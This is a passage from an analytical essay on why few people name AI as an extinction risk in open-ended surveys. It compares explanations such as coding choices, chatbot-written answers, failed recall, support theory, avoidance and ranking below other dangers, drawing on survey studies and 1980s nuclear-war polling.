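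Splitting answers into narrow categories also affects the ranking. The survey's main coder wrote in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk did not make the top ten concerns, which is true of the 51 codes the team used. Combined with alignment and control, existential risk could have reached 7.4%, enough for fourth place, just ahead of jobs. But merging categories would also raise other concerns in the ranking. O'Donovan and colleagues calculated that nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so existential risk would still be far from the top of a list with fewer, broader categories.

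The number of codes allowed per answer affects the percentages, just as the number of picks allowed on a list does. The percentages in the researchers' survey add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes even though the question asked for one thing. If the researchers had allowed only one code per answer, they would have had to count an answer that mentioned both job losses and extinction under just one of them, and at least one of the two figures would have been lower.

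Coders also have to judge what an answer means. The researcher who dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence used nearly all the words a keyword search for existential risk would look for. Another feared that AI's carbon footprint could worsen global warming until society fails, which O'Donovan and colleagues used as an example of an environmental worry. A third wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which they used as an example of unspecified fears about safety. Other coders could reasonably have put the last two under existential risk. The survey's main coder acknowledged that subjective judgment shaped the categories, but also thought that people who know the debates about AI can catch distinctions that software would miss.

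### Answers that chatbots write

An open-ended answer is supposed to show what came to the respondent's mind. But a Prolific participant in a hurry could paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, in which case the pollster would be measuring what chatbots tend to write about extinction.

This could matter a good deal for AI in particular. Chatbots learn from large amounts of text, some of which is about existential risk, so they may name AI more often than the average person does. Suppose a chatbot includes AI in 80% of its lists, and 24% of people who answer for themselves name it. If 18% of participants used a chatbot, 34% of all responses would name AI (0.82 × 24% + 0.18 × 80%), the same as the Observatory's figure for summer 2026. The 80% and the 18% are invented, and the example shows only that a moderate amount of copying could produce the latest rise without any change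 in public opinion, provided that hardly anyone had copied answers in December 2025.

The Observatory's posts describe no check for answers taken from chatbots. A pollster could discourage these answers by blocking pasting, or record how long participants take and whether they leave the page. The pollster could also ask popular chatbots the same question a few hundred times and compare their lists with the participants'. If the extra mentions of AI came mostly from lists that resemble the chatbots' in wording and order, the rise would be less trustworthy.

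## The possibility that the risk does not come to mind

Some people leave AI out of their answers because it doesn't occur to them. They may never have heard the idea that AI could end humanity, or they may know it but not remember it in the minute they spend on the question. Others may avoid thinking about it because it is unpleasant.

A pick list should affect people differently depending on why they did not mention AI unprompted. People who have never heard of the risk need an explanation, and the option "robots / artificial intelligence" hardly provides one, although some will guess what the pollster means. Those who know of the risk but failed to recall it need only a reminder. Those who find it unpleasant can skip the option as easily as they avoided the thought. If the list does raise the figure for AI, failed recall explains the rise more simply than ignorance or avoidance does.

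It is hard to say how many people have never encountered the idea that AI could cause human extinction. In the comments under *Paper Summary*, a forum post about the Existential Risk Observatory's experiments, a reader assumed that most people know of a robot takeover from films such as *The Terminator*. The Observatory replied that more than 90% of its participants had not named AI, robots or anything similar. It inferred that people either consider a takeover very unlikely or expect it more than 100 years from now. Both explanations assume that the participants had considered the idea. But someone who has seen *The Terminator* may not think of it when a pollster asks about extinction, because they remember it only as a film.

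Having heard of AI is not enough to make people name it as an extinction risk. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory's report on its second round of experiments, at least 80% of the participants in every group knew of ChatGPT in April 2023, when only 12% named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Most of those who didn't name it either didn't connect AI with extinction or didn't find the connection convincing.

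### Recall and recognition

An open question requires respondents to recall an answer from memory, which is usually harder than recognizing one on a pick list. Someone who knows the names of all seven of Snow White's dwarfs may recall only five when asked, but immediately pick out the other two from a list.

People search their memories using whatever cues the question gives them. Many people closely associate the word "extinction" with dinosaurs, which may help explain why a quarter of the British respondents named asteroids and other cosmic events. Few people associate extinction with computers in the same way.

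The Observatory's question may also steer people away from AI by asking for "events". Wars and asteroid strikes are events, but AI is a technology, so a person has to think of something it might do, such as escape human control, to fit it into the question. Elsey and Moss asked British respondents for three "things" instead, which should have made AI easier to think of.

The wording of an open question can greatly change which problems people volunteer. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) examined why so few Americans named global warming as the country's most important problem. According to ScienceBlog, one of its surveys, of 906 adults in September 2009, randomly assigned people to different open questions. About 49% of those who got the usual wording named the economy or unemployment, and hardly anyone named the environment. Among those asked about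 the most serious problem facing the planet if nobody does anything to stop it, the environment and global warming were the most common answers.

However, that change altered the question's subject, whereas asking for "events" is nearly the same as asking for "things". The available figures don't suggest that the word "events" makes people mention AI much less often. In 2024, the Observatory's American participants named AI more often when asked for events than the British did when asked for things, though differences between the countries could hide a small effect of the wording.

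The first answers a person retrieves can also block later ones, which psychologists call output interference. When Joan, the invented bus driver, thinks of nuclear war, she is reminded of related threats, such as the war in Ukraine or a third world war. These come to mind more easily than anything unrelated, and become easier to recall each time she returns to them. If few people's first answers lead to AI, this interference would reduce mentions of AI more than mentions of most other causes of extinction.

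If blocking were strong, related answers should tend to appear together. For example, people who wrote "nuclear war" should be more likely to write "world war" too. Elsey and Moss looked for associations among the risks in the British survey. Nobody could name more than three risks, so each answer left less room for others. Elsey and Moss accounted for this by comparing the real data with 1,000 random reshufflings that kept the number of answers per person the same. They found no association that they considered both robust and interesting enough to emphasise. This is weak evidence against blocking, since we can learn little about the order of someone's thoughts from three answers.

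How easily a danger comes to mind can also affect how likely people think it is, even after somebody has named it. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had people estimate how often various causes of death occur. Participants consistently overestimated some causes and underestimated others, partly because they had heard more about some or found them easier to remember or imagine. They couldn't correct for these biases even when the researchers told them to avoid them. If the same holds for extinction, a pick list reminds people of AI, but they may still judge it an unlikely cause because they can't imagine how it would kill everyone.

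### Causes that people don't notice are missing

Joan has little reason to keep searching if her list of causes already feels complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how well people notice when a list of possible causes is missing something. A fault tree is an engineers' diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of fault. Their trees showed reasons a car might fail to start and had four to eight branches.

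Suppose a tree has branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and all other problems, and that ignition faults account for 15% of failures. If somebody deletes the ignition branch, the share for "all other problems" should rise by 15 percentage points, because ignition faults now belong there. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people largely overlooked the problems a tree left out, and judged the remaining branches as though the tree covered nearly everything.

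Joan's three answers may have the same effect. Once she has written nuclear war, climate change and another Covid, her list seems complete, and she doesn't notice that AI is missing. But the effect may be weaker for her than for the participants in the experiments. They were looking at a diagram that somebody else had drawn, and may have trusted that person to include whatever mattered, whereas Joan knows that she wrote her own list in thirty seconds.

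The experiments apply more directly to questions that offer a list of answers. People who read YouGov's ten causes probably don't notice what the list leaves out, so the listed causes get some picks that would otherwise have gone to other causes. The 1978 results therefore give equally good reasons to think that the open question understates AI and that the list overstates every cause it includes.

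Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the trees' branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people consider that part of the tree more important. By analogy, offering "new technology, such as AI" as a poll answer might raise the figure for technology only slightly, while giving AI its own line, as YouGov did, would raise it more.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general theory that accounts for this splitting effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), they argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. If H is the hypothesis in question and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is:

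P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s(H) and s(A) are the support for each. When somebody splits the category H into its parts, H₁ and H₂, the theory holds that:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Listing what a category contains never lowers its total support and usually raises it, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid.

Suppose that Joan is judging which cause would be responsible if humanity went extinct, and that "technology" has 5 points of support in her mind and all other causes together have 15. She gives technology a probability of 5/20, or 25%. A pollster then splits technology into AI and other technologies. Now that she is considering AI by name, it gets 4 points, and other technologies get 3. Together they have 7, so their probability is 7/22, or about 32%. Joan has learned nothing new about any technology, but her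 estimate has risen by 7 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

Joan might still not pick AI. If she had left technology out of her top three because it had too little support, AI would get in only if it had more support by itself than the whole category had before. The inequality allows this but doesn't guarantee it. In the example, AI has 4 points and technology had 5, so AI still falls short. Support theory therefore explains why AI gains support when it is named, but it doesn't establish whether the gain is large enough to close the gap between 9% and 17%.

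The theory also implies that people judge a hypothesis less likely when its alternatives are spelled out. If a pollster asks Joan to weigh AI, which has 4 points of support, against "any other cause", which has only 12, she gives AI 4/16, or 25%. If the pollster names the other causes one by one, their support rises to 18 points and AI falls to 4/22, or 18%. This may help explain why polls that ask about AI alone, leaving all the other outcomes lumped together, often report so much belief in the risk.

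Naming a possibility can make it seem more likely even when people have no reason to take the naming as a hint from the researcher that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, where the number was the last digit of each person's phone number. That digit carries no hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Hints may still add to the effect in a poll, where someone chose the listed options deliberately.

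Later experiments found exceptions to the theory. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them should add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported sums both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The formula is therefore an approximation, and applying it to AI extinction risk relies on an analogy with other judgments.

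### Whether open answers reflect what matters to people

Defenders of open questions can reply that failing to think of AI is informative, because if a danger mattered to someone, they would probably think of it when asked. The political scientist John Geer tested two versions of the worry that open questions measure something other than what matters to respondents.

The first version, that open-ended questions reward people who are good at putting their views into words, does not explain why respondents to the British extinction survey left out AI. Nine in ten of them named exactly three risks. This fits Geer's findings from questions used by the Center for Political Studies. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* reports that almost everyone answered them, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open-ended questions in general.

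The second version is that open answers capture only what comes to mind first. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested experimentally whether these answers reflect the concerns that are important to respondents. He concluded that, on balance, they do, and suggested that pollsters ask more open-ended questions. Chang, Ferguson and colleagues cite Geer, among others, when they write that open answers can reveal what is "actually on people's minds".

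If Geer's result carries over, most people who leave AI out don't consider it an important concern, which counts against the idea that the 9% figure leaves out a large, deeply worried public. But people think often about what matters to them, so important concerns usually come to mind easily. The exception is a belief that someone holds but has no use for. Joan never acts on her belief that AI could cause extinction, so she has little occasion to think about it. An open question can measure her important concerns accurately and still miss this belief.

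The extinction question also differs from questions about political issues. It asks what could happen, so respondents may name a cause that doesn't worry them. Hardly anyone worries much about asteroids, yet 25% of British respondents named cosmic events. People evidently name such causes if they strongly associate them with extinction.

The survey format is also a reason for caution. An interviewer can ask "Anything else?" and wait, but a web page just shows three blanks. *Open Questions Self-Administered on the Web versus Interviewer-Administered in Person* (2024) compared the two methods using the 2016 American National Election Study, and noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how open questions perform when people answer them alone. In all the open-question surveys on AI extinction that supply the main figures here, respondents answered alone.

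### What changes after a news item

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory directly tested whether people name AI more often after it is brought to their attention. As *Paper Summary* describes, she recruited 500 American and Dutch adults on Prolific, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the Observatory's usual question about causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would be the cause. They then read a news article or watched a video about the risk from AI and answered both questions again.

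Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as increased if they named AI only the second time or moved it higher in their top three. By this measure, awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

Everyone counted in the 40% named AI the second time. Fewer than 10% of participants had named it the first time, so at least 30% added it after seeing the item. Awareness didn't increase in the remaining 60%, and people who had already named AI make up at most 10 points of that 60%. At least half of the participants therefore left AI out minutes after reading or watching something about the danger. The idea must have been fresh in their minds, so a failure to recall it can't explain their answers. They either didn't believe the item or considered three other causes more likely.

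People may have added AI because they learned something new, because the item reminded them of something they already believed, or because they wanted to please the researcher.

The probability estimates give some support to the second explanation. Participants gave AI an average chance of 13.5% of causing extinction before seeing the item and 20.3% afterwards. The estimate rose by half, while the share of people naming AI rose at least fourfold. We would expect this if many participants already thought AI fairly dangerous when asked about it, but didn't think of it by themselves. But a few very high estimates can raise an average a lot, and some participants may have made up a number on the spot.

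Participants answered the probability question both before and after they saw the article or video. Because the question connected AI with extinction, it may by itself have reminded some of them of the risk. Georgiadis had no comparison group that answered everything twice without seeing a news item, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise the news items caused.

The lack of a comparison group also makes it harder to rule out that participants mentioned AI to please the researchers. When researchers ask a question, show a video about AI destroying humanity and ask the question again, most people can guess which answer the researchers want. Paid participants may be especially inclined to give it. Still, at least half of the participants didn't, even though they only had to write "AI".

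The Observatory's second round, in April 2023, offers another way to compare the explanations. It tested seven items on 350 Americans, and *AI X-risk in the News* reports the results for each item. Awareness increased in 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist*, and in 48% of those who saw items from CNBC, CNN or *Time* (an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI). For Fox News it increased in only about 30%. More than 80% of participants had some trust in each of the first four outlets, while 55% of those who read the Fox article and 62% of those who watched the Fox video trusted Fox.

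Pooling the four trusted items gives 49% of 200 people, against about 30% of 100 for Fox, a larger difference than chance would readily produce. If the items worked only as reminders, trust in the outlet shouldn't matter much, since a distrusted report about AI still brings AI to mind. A wish to please the researcher should also have much the same effect whatever the source. The difference therefore suggests that some participants were persuaded of something they hadn't believed before.

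However, the items differed in many other ways. For instance, those from CNBC, CNN and *Time* featured well-known people or professors, and longer articles tended to have more effect than short ones. The pattern also did not hold for the probability estimates. The Fox video raised the average by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did, while a second article in *Time* raised it by about 4.

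How long the effect lasts would help show whether it comes from a reminder or a new belief, because reminders usually fade faster. The Observatory measured only the immediate effect in both rounds. Georgiadis pointed to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that research wasn't about AI. The best sign that attention to AI can have a lasting effect is the rise in the Observatory's first, unprompted figure from 7% in 2022 to 34% in 2026. Participants gave those answers before the researchers had shown them anything, so a wish to please the researchers after a video can't explain the rise. But news coverage could have both taught people about the risk and reminded them of it, so we can't tell from the rise which matters more.

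The size of the experimental effect may not apply to the general public either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific participants are more liberal and more educated than other Americans, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Participants with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly to the items than others, so a sample with many graduates would tend to exaggerate the effect.

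### Turning away from thoughts of death

People might also fail to mention AI because they avoid thinking about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason warnings about extinction haven't led to a mass movement. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the reminder. On this view, a slogan about everybody dying gets attention at first, but most people then dismiss it.

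To see which warnings work best, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, and each message received a score relative to the others based on their choices.

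Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. It didn't measure recall, because the respondents had the messages in front of them. It also didn't measure belief, since someone may be convinced that AI could cause extinction and still find a message about their children's safety a better reason to sign a petition. The scores are relative, so they don't show whether people found the existential messages unconvincing or only less compelling than the rest.

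Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know how campaigners should talk about AI, so they measured what motivates people to act. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation. The group recommends building public pressure around jobs and children in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management theory applies to messages about AI.

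Avoidance of thinking about death doesn't explain their results especially well. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten death on a vast scale, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk. Inequality, which isn't a deadly subject, was among the weaker themes. Focus group participants discussing the dangers to children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so people were willing to think about death when it involved someone they could imagine.

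Fear doesn't seem to put people off either, at least when they have agreed to read the message. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises a University of Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans and found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to making people see AI as a greater risk. If frightening messages mostly led people to shut out the danger, they should have had little effect or the opposite effect. But participants in a study can't scroll past the message as they might at home, so the experiment may miss the kind of avoidance that matters most.

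A stronger objection to avoidance as an explanation is that people who answer the extinction question with "nuclear war, climate change, pandemic" have plainly thought about the death of all humans. Nuclear weapons are among the causes that people now name most readily, even though Americans in the 1980s seldom thought about nuclear war and were frightened when researchers raised it. Avoidance would explain why people leave out AI only if they found extinction by AI more unpleasant to think about than extinction by nuclear war, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

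Avoidance is more plausible when people are asked what worries them about AI, because they can answer without thinking about death. Even then, the self-reference effect, which Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss, may explain more. This is the tendency for people to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Joan has had scam calls and her granddaughter talks to a chatbot, so those dangers come to mind at once. Nothing in her life reminds her of extinction by AI, so she can forget about it without trying to.

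## The possibility that the risk is considered and ranked below others

A respondent may think of AI but rank other dangers above it. If Joan remembers AI but fills her three blanks with dangers she thinks are more likely or nearer, she isn't concealing anything, and her answers to the open question accurately reflect her opinion.

If many people have considered the risk of extinction from AI and ranked it below other dangers, it should also rank low when a pollster names it and asks them to compare it with those dangers.

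### Choosing the likeliest cause from a list

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on Prolific and used a statistical model to correct for differences between its sample and the population. Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. In a later question, they chose the most likely cause of extinction from a list that included AI.

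Only 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five named causes. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and pandemics were second lowest with 8%. A reader who commented on the results gave the other two figures as 27% for climate change and 9% for asteroid impacts.

Forgetting can't explain the 4%, because respondents could see AI among the options and had just answered two questions about whether it would cause extinction.

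Most respondents thought extinction by AI unlikely. Only 9% considered it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". But ranking also mattered among those who took the risk seriously. Only 4% of adults made AI their first choice, so at least 18% of adults, or more than four-fifths of that 22%, must have seen at least a moderate likelihood within 50 years and still not chosen AI first.

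As Rethink Priorities pointed out in reply to the commenter, a single choice doesn't show how many people would have put AI second or third. The Existential Risk Observatory's American survey from the same month, which also used Prolific, gives a rough idea. In that survey, 12% of participants named AI among three causes in their own words, so AI made up about 4% of the answers. AI's share of the single choices from Rethink Priorities' list was the same, which suggests that listing AI did not lead many more people to choose it. The comparison is loose, however, because people probably name AI second or third more often than first, in which case the list did raise its share of first choices.

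Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and believing that AI could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who believe that extinction could happen. The low level of worry is consistent with people ranking AI below other dangers, but it is equally consistent with poor recall, since people who seldom worry about a danger have little practice recalling it.

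The estimates for 10 and 50 years also show that some people see AI as a danger for later decades. In YouGov's poll from the same month, 44% thought extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely, but the poll set no time limit, and Rethink Priorities noted that some respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future.

This could account for part of the British gap, because only the open survey limited its question to the next 100 years. For people who expect AI to become deadly later than that, AI really does rank differently on the two questions. Nobody has measured how many people expect this, but the effect may be small because 100 years is a long time for a technology that changes so quickly.

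The American poll also came before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the share of the Observatory's participants who name AI has nearly tripled since. More people would probably make AI their first choice today.

### The reasons people give

In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and invited them to explain their answers in their own words. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a second checked the sorting. An explanation could count towards several themes.

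| Reason for disagreeing | People (approx.) | % of those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 123 | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 80 | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 74 | 21.6 |
| Humans will control AI | 30 | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 30 | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 17 | 5.0 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 10 | 2.9 |

Half of the people who disagreed said that other priorities matter more, that AI is not a threat yet, or both. About 8% said both. One wrote that environmental change would "make us extinct way way sooner than AI". Another did not believe that AI would pose "an extinction level threat within the next century". Both respondents would presumably leave AI out of a list of the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, even if they remembered it.

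The 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction ruled it out as a cause rather than ranking it below others. In the formula for unprompted mentions, they lack the first factor, belief. Some of them still thought AI was dangerous in other ways. One considered governments that use AI against their own people a much greater danger than a rogue AI. Ruling AI out is hard to distinguish in practice from ranking it very low, since a person who writes "AI won't cause extinction" may mean only that it is very unlikely.

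The statement probably encouraged people to make comparisons by setting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents objected to that pairing, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". But respondents also often brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention, so they were making some comparisons of their own.

A bigger difficulty is that these people were explaining what deserves priority, not what is likely to cause extinction. Someone could think AI is the greater long-term threat and still want governments to deal with climate change first because it is already doing damage. Rethink Priorities also warned that people don't always know why they hold an opinion and may make up a reason when asked.

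The study therefore shows that ranking is a common reason for dismissing AI, but it doesn't show how common that reason is among people who leave AI out of an open survey. People who agreed with the statement could also rank three other dangers above AI, and Rethink Priorities didn't analyze their explanations.

Younger people may be more likely than older people to rank other concerns above AI extinction risk. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities connected this with climate change, which younger people in the British survey were also more likely to name. It found the difference while looking for patterns in the data, so another survey is needed to confirm it.

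### Competition for three spaces

In the British open survey, Elsey and Moss found that 75% of people named war or weapons of mass destruction, and 65% named climate change or another environmental problem. Someone who named one of each had only one blank left for AI, pandemics, asteroids or any other risk.

Competition from other risks may explain why Reform UK voters tended to name AI most often, a pattern Elsey and Moss found after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and education. The result surprised them because Reform, unlike its rivals, had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. They suggested that Reform voters might have had more room for AI in their answers because fewer of them named climate change and, to a lesser extent, pandemics, but they advised treating the finding with caution.

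To see how it could work, imagine 100 voters, of whom 8 have AI among their top three causes and another 10 have it in fourth place. Suppose that 6 of those 10 have climate change somewhere in their top three. If these 6 come to believe that climate change is harmless, everything below it moves up a place and AI enters their top three. The number who name AI goes from 8 to 14, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. (These numbers are invented.)

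Two other results are similar. In the same survey, people from ethnic groups other than white and Asian named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often than white respondents did, and tended to name AI more often. In the American poll of April 2023, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause, and Rethink Priorities thought that some Republicans who didn't choose climate change had chosen AI instead. AI was on the list in that poll, so competition for space can also affect closed questions that limit the number of answers.

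Non-voters are harder to explain this way. Like Reform voters, they seemed especially unlikely to name climate change, yet Elsey and Moss singled out Reform voters for naming AI. Perhaps non-voters named something else instead, or perhaps Reform voters think AI is more dangerous than other people do. To find out, Elsey and Moss suggested having people rate the likelihood of each danger separately. Respondents could then rate AI highly without leaving less room for other dangers. If Reform voters still rate AI higher than other people do, the difference between the parties is genuine.

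However, a shortage of space can't be the main reason why people leave AI out. Many of YouGov's respondents did not use all their picks, yet 83% did not choose AI in 2023 even though it was on the list. If AI had been a close fourth for most people, more of them would have used a spare pick on it. Most people apparently rank AI well below the dangers they name, or don't think of it as a likely cause of extinction at all.

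### Nuclear war as the most important problem

Survey researchers faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s. Americans said they were frightened of nuclear war, but few named it when Gallup and other pollsters asked what the country's most important problem was. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick, 1986) investigated why.

The researchers tested whether the open question explained the low figure, since it might collect superficial answers about whatever was on people's minds that day. They found that the form of the question was not the cause. Most Americans thought that a nuclear war would not happen, or that it was too distant to be the most important problem. Thompson (1992), in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, adds from the same research that men were nearly twice as likely as women to deny that such a war was possible.

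Nuclear war is the closest precedent for AI, and it supports ranking over the other explanations. Nearly everyone had heard of nuclear war and hardly anyone would have felt silly mentioning it, but people seldom did. The precedent shows that a danger that could kill hundreds of millions of people can go unmentioned because people have considered it and put other things first, but not that the same is true of AI, which is much less familiar than nuclear war was in 1986.

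Other surveys from the period partly agree. According to Fiske, about a quarter of Americans thought a nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, another quarter fairly unlikely, and a quarter fairly likely. People gave higher estimates over a lifetime, averaging one in two in Chicago and one in three in Pittsburgh. People who give such answers think nuclear war could happen, but they may well regard it as too distant to be today's biggest problem. Americans' estimates for extinction by AI show the same tendency to place the danger later, more than doubling between the 10-year and 50-year questions.

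People can also expect a disaster soon and still give it a low priority. *Making the threat of nuclear war personal*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, cites a poll in which 54% of millennials thought a nuclear attack likely within the next decade. Yet nuclear war seems to be far down their list of concerns. One explanation CISAC mentions is that young people feel they can do nothing about it. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) reported the same feeling among most adults in the 1980s and argued that, if they were right, it wasn't irrational for them to remain unworried. Fiske added that people respond to many other political issues in much the same way.

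A sense of helplessness can explain why people don't call nuclear war or AI the country's most important problem, because a "problem" suggests something somebody could solve. It explains answers to the extinction question less well. Nobody can do much about a large solar flare, but cosmic events were among the most common answers in Britain.

*The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath, allows a rough test of whether reminding people of a danger makes them think it more likely. It was broadcast in the United States in November 1983, and Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of its effects. People thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, whether or not they had watched the film, because the media were full of it. This faded after several weeks. The film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was.

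If people responded the same way to AI, a reminder would bring the risk to mind without moving it up the ranking, and most people who had left it out would leave it out again. The results of the Observatory's news experiments are less clear. At least half of the participants still left AI out after a news item, but the average estimate of its danger rose noticeably. Americans in 1983 had lived with nuclear weapons for almost forty years and had settled views about them, whereas many of the Observatory's participants had probably never heard anyone argue that AI was dangerous. The news items could therefore change their judgment as well as remind them of the risk.

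### Unfinished sentences about the future

Psychologists have also measured how often people bring up nuclear war when nobody has mentioned it. In one test, people complete ten sentences, five beginning "I worry about" and five "One of my fears regarding the future is". Researchers count someone as spontaneously concerned if nuclear war appears in any of the ten. Thompson reports earlier results of 7.6% for American students in 1965 and 18.1% in 1986. His own surveys of Canadian students found 18.5% in early 1990 and 7.6% in mid-1991, a few months after the Gulf War.

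More than four in five students didn't mention nuclear war, and lack of space can't explain this, because ten sentences leave plenty of room. But the sentences are about worries, and students have many that are more personal. Thompson cites the argument that people who don't mention nuclear war may have other things on their minds, such as raising a family.

Thompson also asked his participants to estimate the chance of nuclear war over periods from the next week to beyond their lifetimes. Students and infantry soldiers gave higher estimates in 1991 than similar groups had given in 1990, but they did not mention nuclear war more often, and male students mentioned it significantly less. Across the whole 1991 sample of 279 people, the correlation between mentioning nuclear war and thinking it likely in the near future was only 0.13, so differences in judged likelihood accounted for less than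 2% of the differences in who mentioned it.

If people mentioned dangers according to how likely they thought those dangers were, the two measures should have risen together. Thompson concluded that the unfinished sentences mostly pick up what is on people's minds, which favors the recall explanation over the ranking one. But he also cites an earlier study in which about four in five people gave the same concerns a month later, so their answers were more than passing thoughts.

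Thompson's evidence is weaker than that of Schuman and colleagues, who set out to test the form of the question itself. Thompson compared small groups of different people a year apart (65 students in 1990 and 79 in 1991). His result is still a reason not to assume that how often people mention a risk unprompted closely matches how likely they think it is. Answers to the extinction question should match perceived likelihood more closely than answers to the unfinished sentences, because the question directly asks respondents for the most likely causes.

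All of this research describes people who lived through the Cold War or its immediate aftermath. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* notes that psychologists published almost nothing on nuclear risk between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, so there is little evidence on whether later generations rank such dangers the same way.

### How the wording changes the ranking

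How a danger ranks can depend on the question. Nuclear war was a rare answer when pollsters asked for the country's most important problem, but it is one of the most common when they ask what could cause human extinction.

Their first experiment, in September 2009, compared four open questions, and the table shows the first problem that people mentioned.

| What the question asked for | Economy or jobs | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
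|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem for the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem for the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem for the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious problem for the world in the future if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

The environment went from being rarely mentioned to being the most common answer, even though respondents were not given a list that included it. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later gave nearly the same result for the two most different versions of the question, with the environment rising from 2% to 21%.

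In a third experiment, Yeager and colleagues divided 3,486 people among twelve versions of the question to find out which words mattered. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 percentage points. Asking about the future instead of today added 6 points, and adding the condition that nothing is done to stop the problem added 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference. The effect of each change didn't seem to depend on the rest of the wording.

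In the telephone survey, 24% of people who wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into the world's future problems named the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less effort.

The experiments can't completely separate ranking from recall, because words such as "world" and "future" may also help people think of global warming. But better recall would not by itself explain why people stopped naming the economy. They could presumably remember it just as well in every version, and stopped naming it because it no longer seemed the best answer.

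Broader questions barely increased mentions of nuclear weapons. These mentions never rose above 3% in the first two experiments, although nuclear weapons threaten the whole world and the future as much as global warming does. Broadening a question therefore increases mentions of some dangers but not others, depending on what people already think about them.

These results do little to explain the low figure for AI in the British open survey, since its question already covered all of humanity and the future. It lacked only the condition that nobody acts. Yeager and colleagues had included that condition because they suspected that people leave out problems they expect society to solve. Some people do think this way about AI, since 8.8% of the disagreeing Americans trusted humans to control it. Someone who believes AI would be deadly without regulation but expects governments to regulate it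 has good reason to leave it out of the three most likely causes of extinction. Adding the condition might lead such people to name AI, but the pollster would then be measuring how dangerous they think unregulated AI is, rather than how likely they think AI is to kill everyone.

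## The possibility that the risk is considered and withheld

A respondent might also think of AI and rank it third, but type "asteroid" instead of "robots" because they fear looking silly. Rethink Priorities suggested this kind of self-censorship as one possible reason for the gap between prompted and unprompted answers in Britain.

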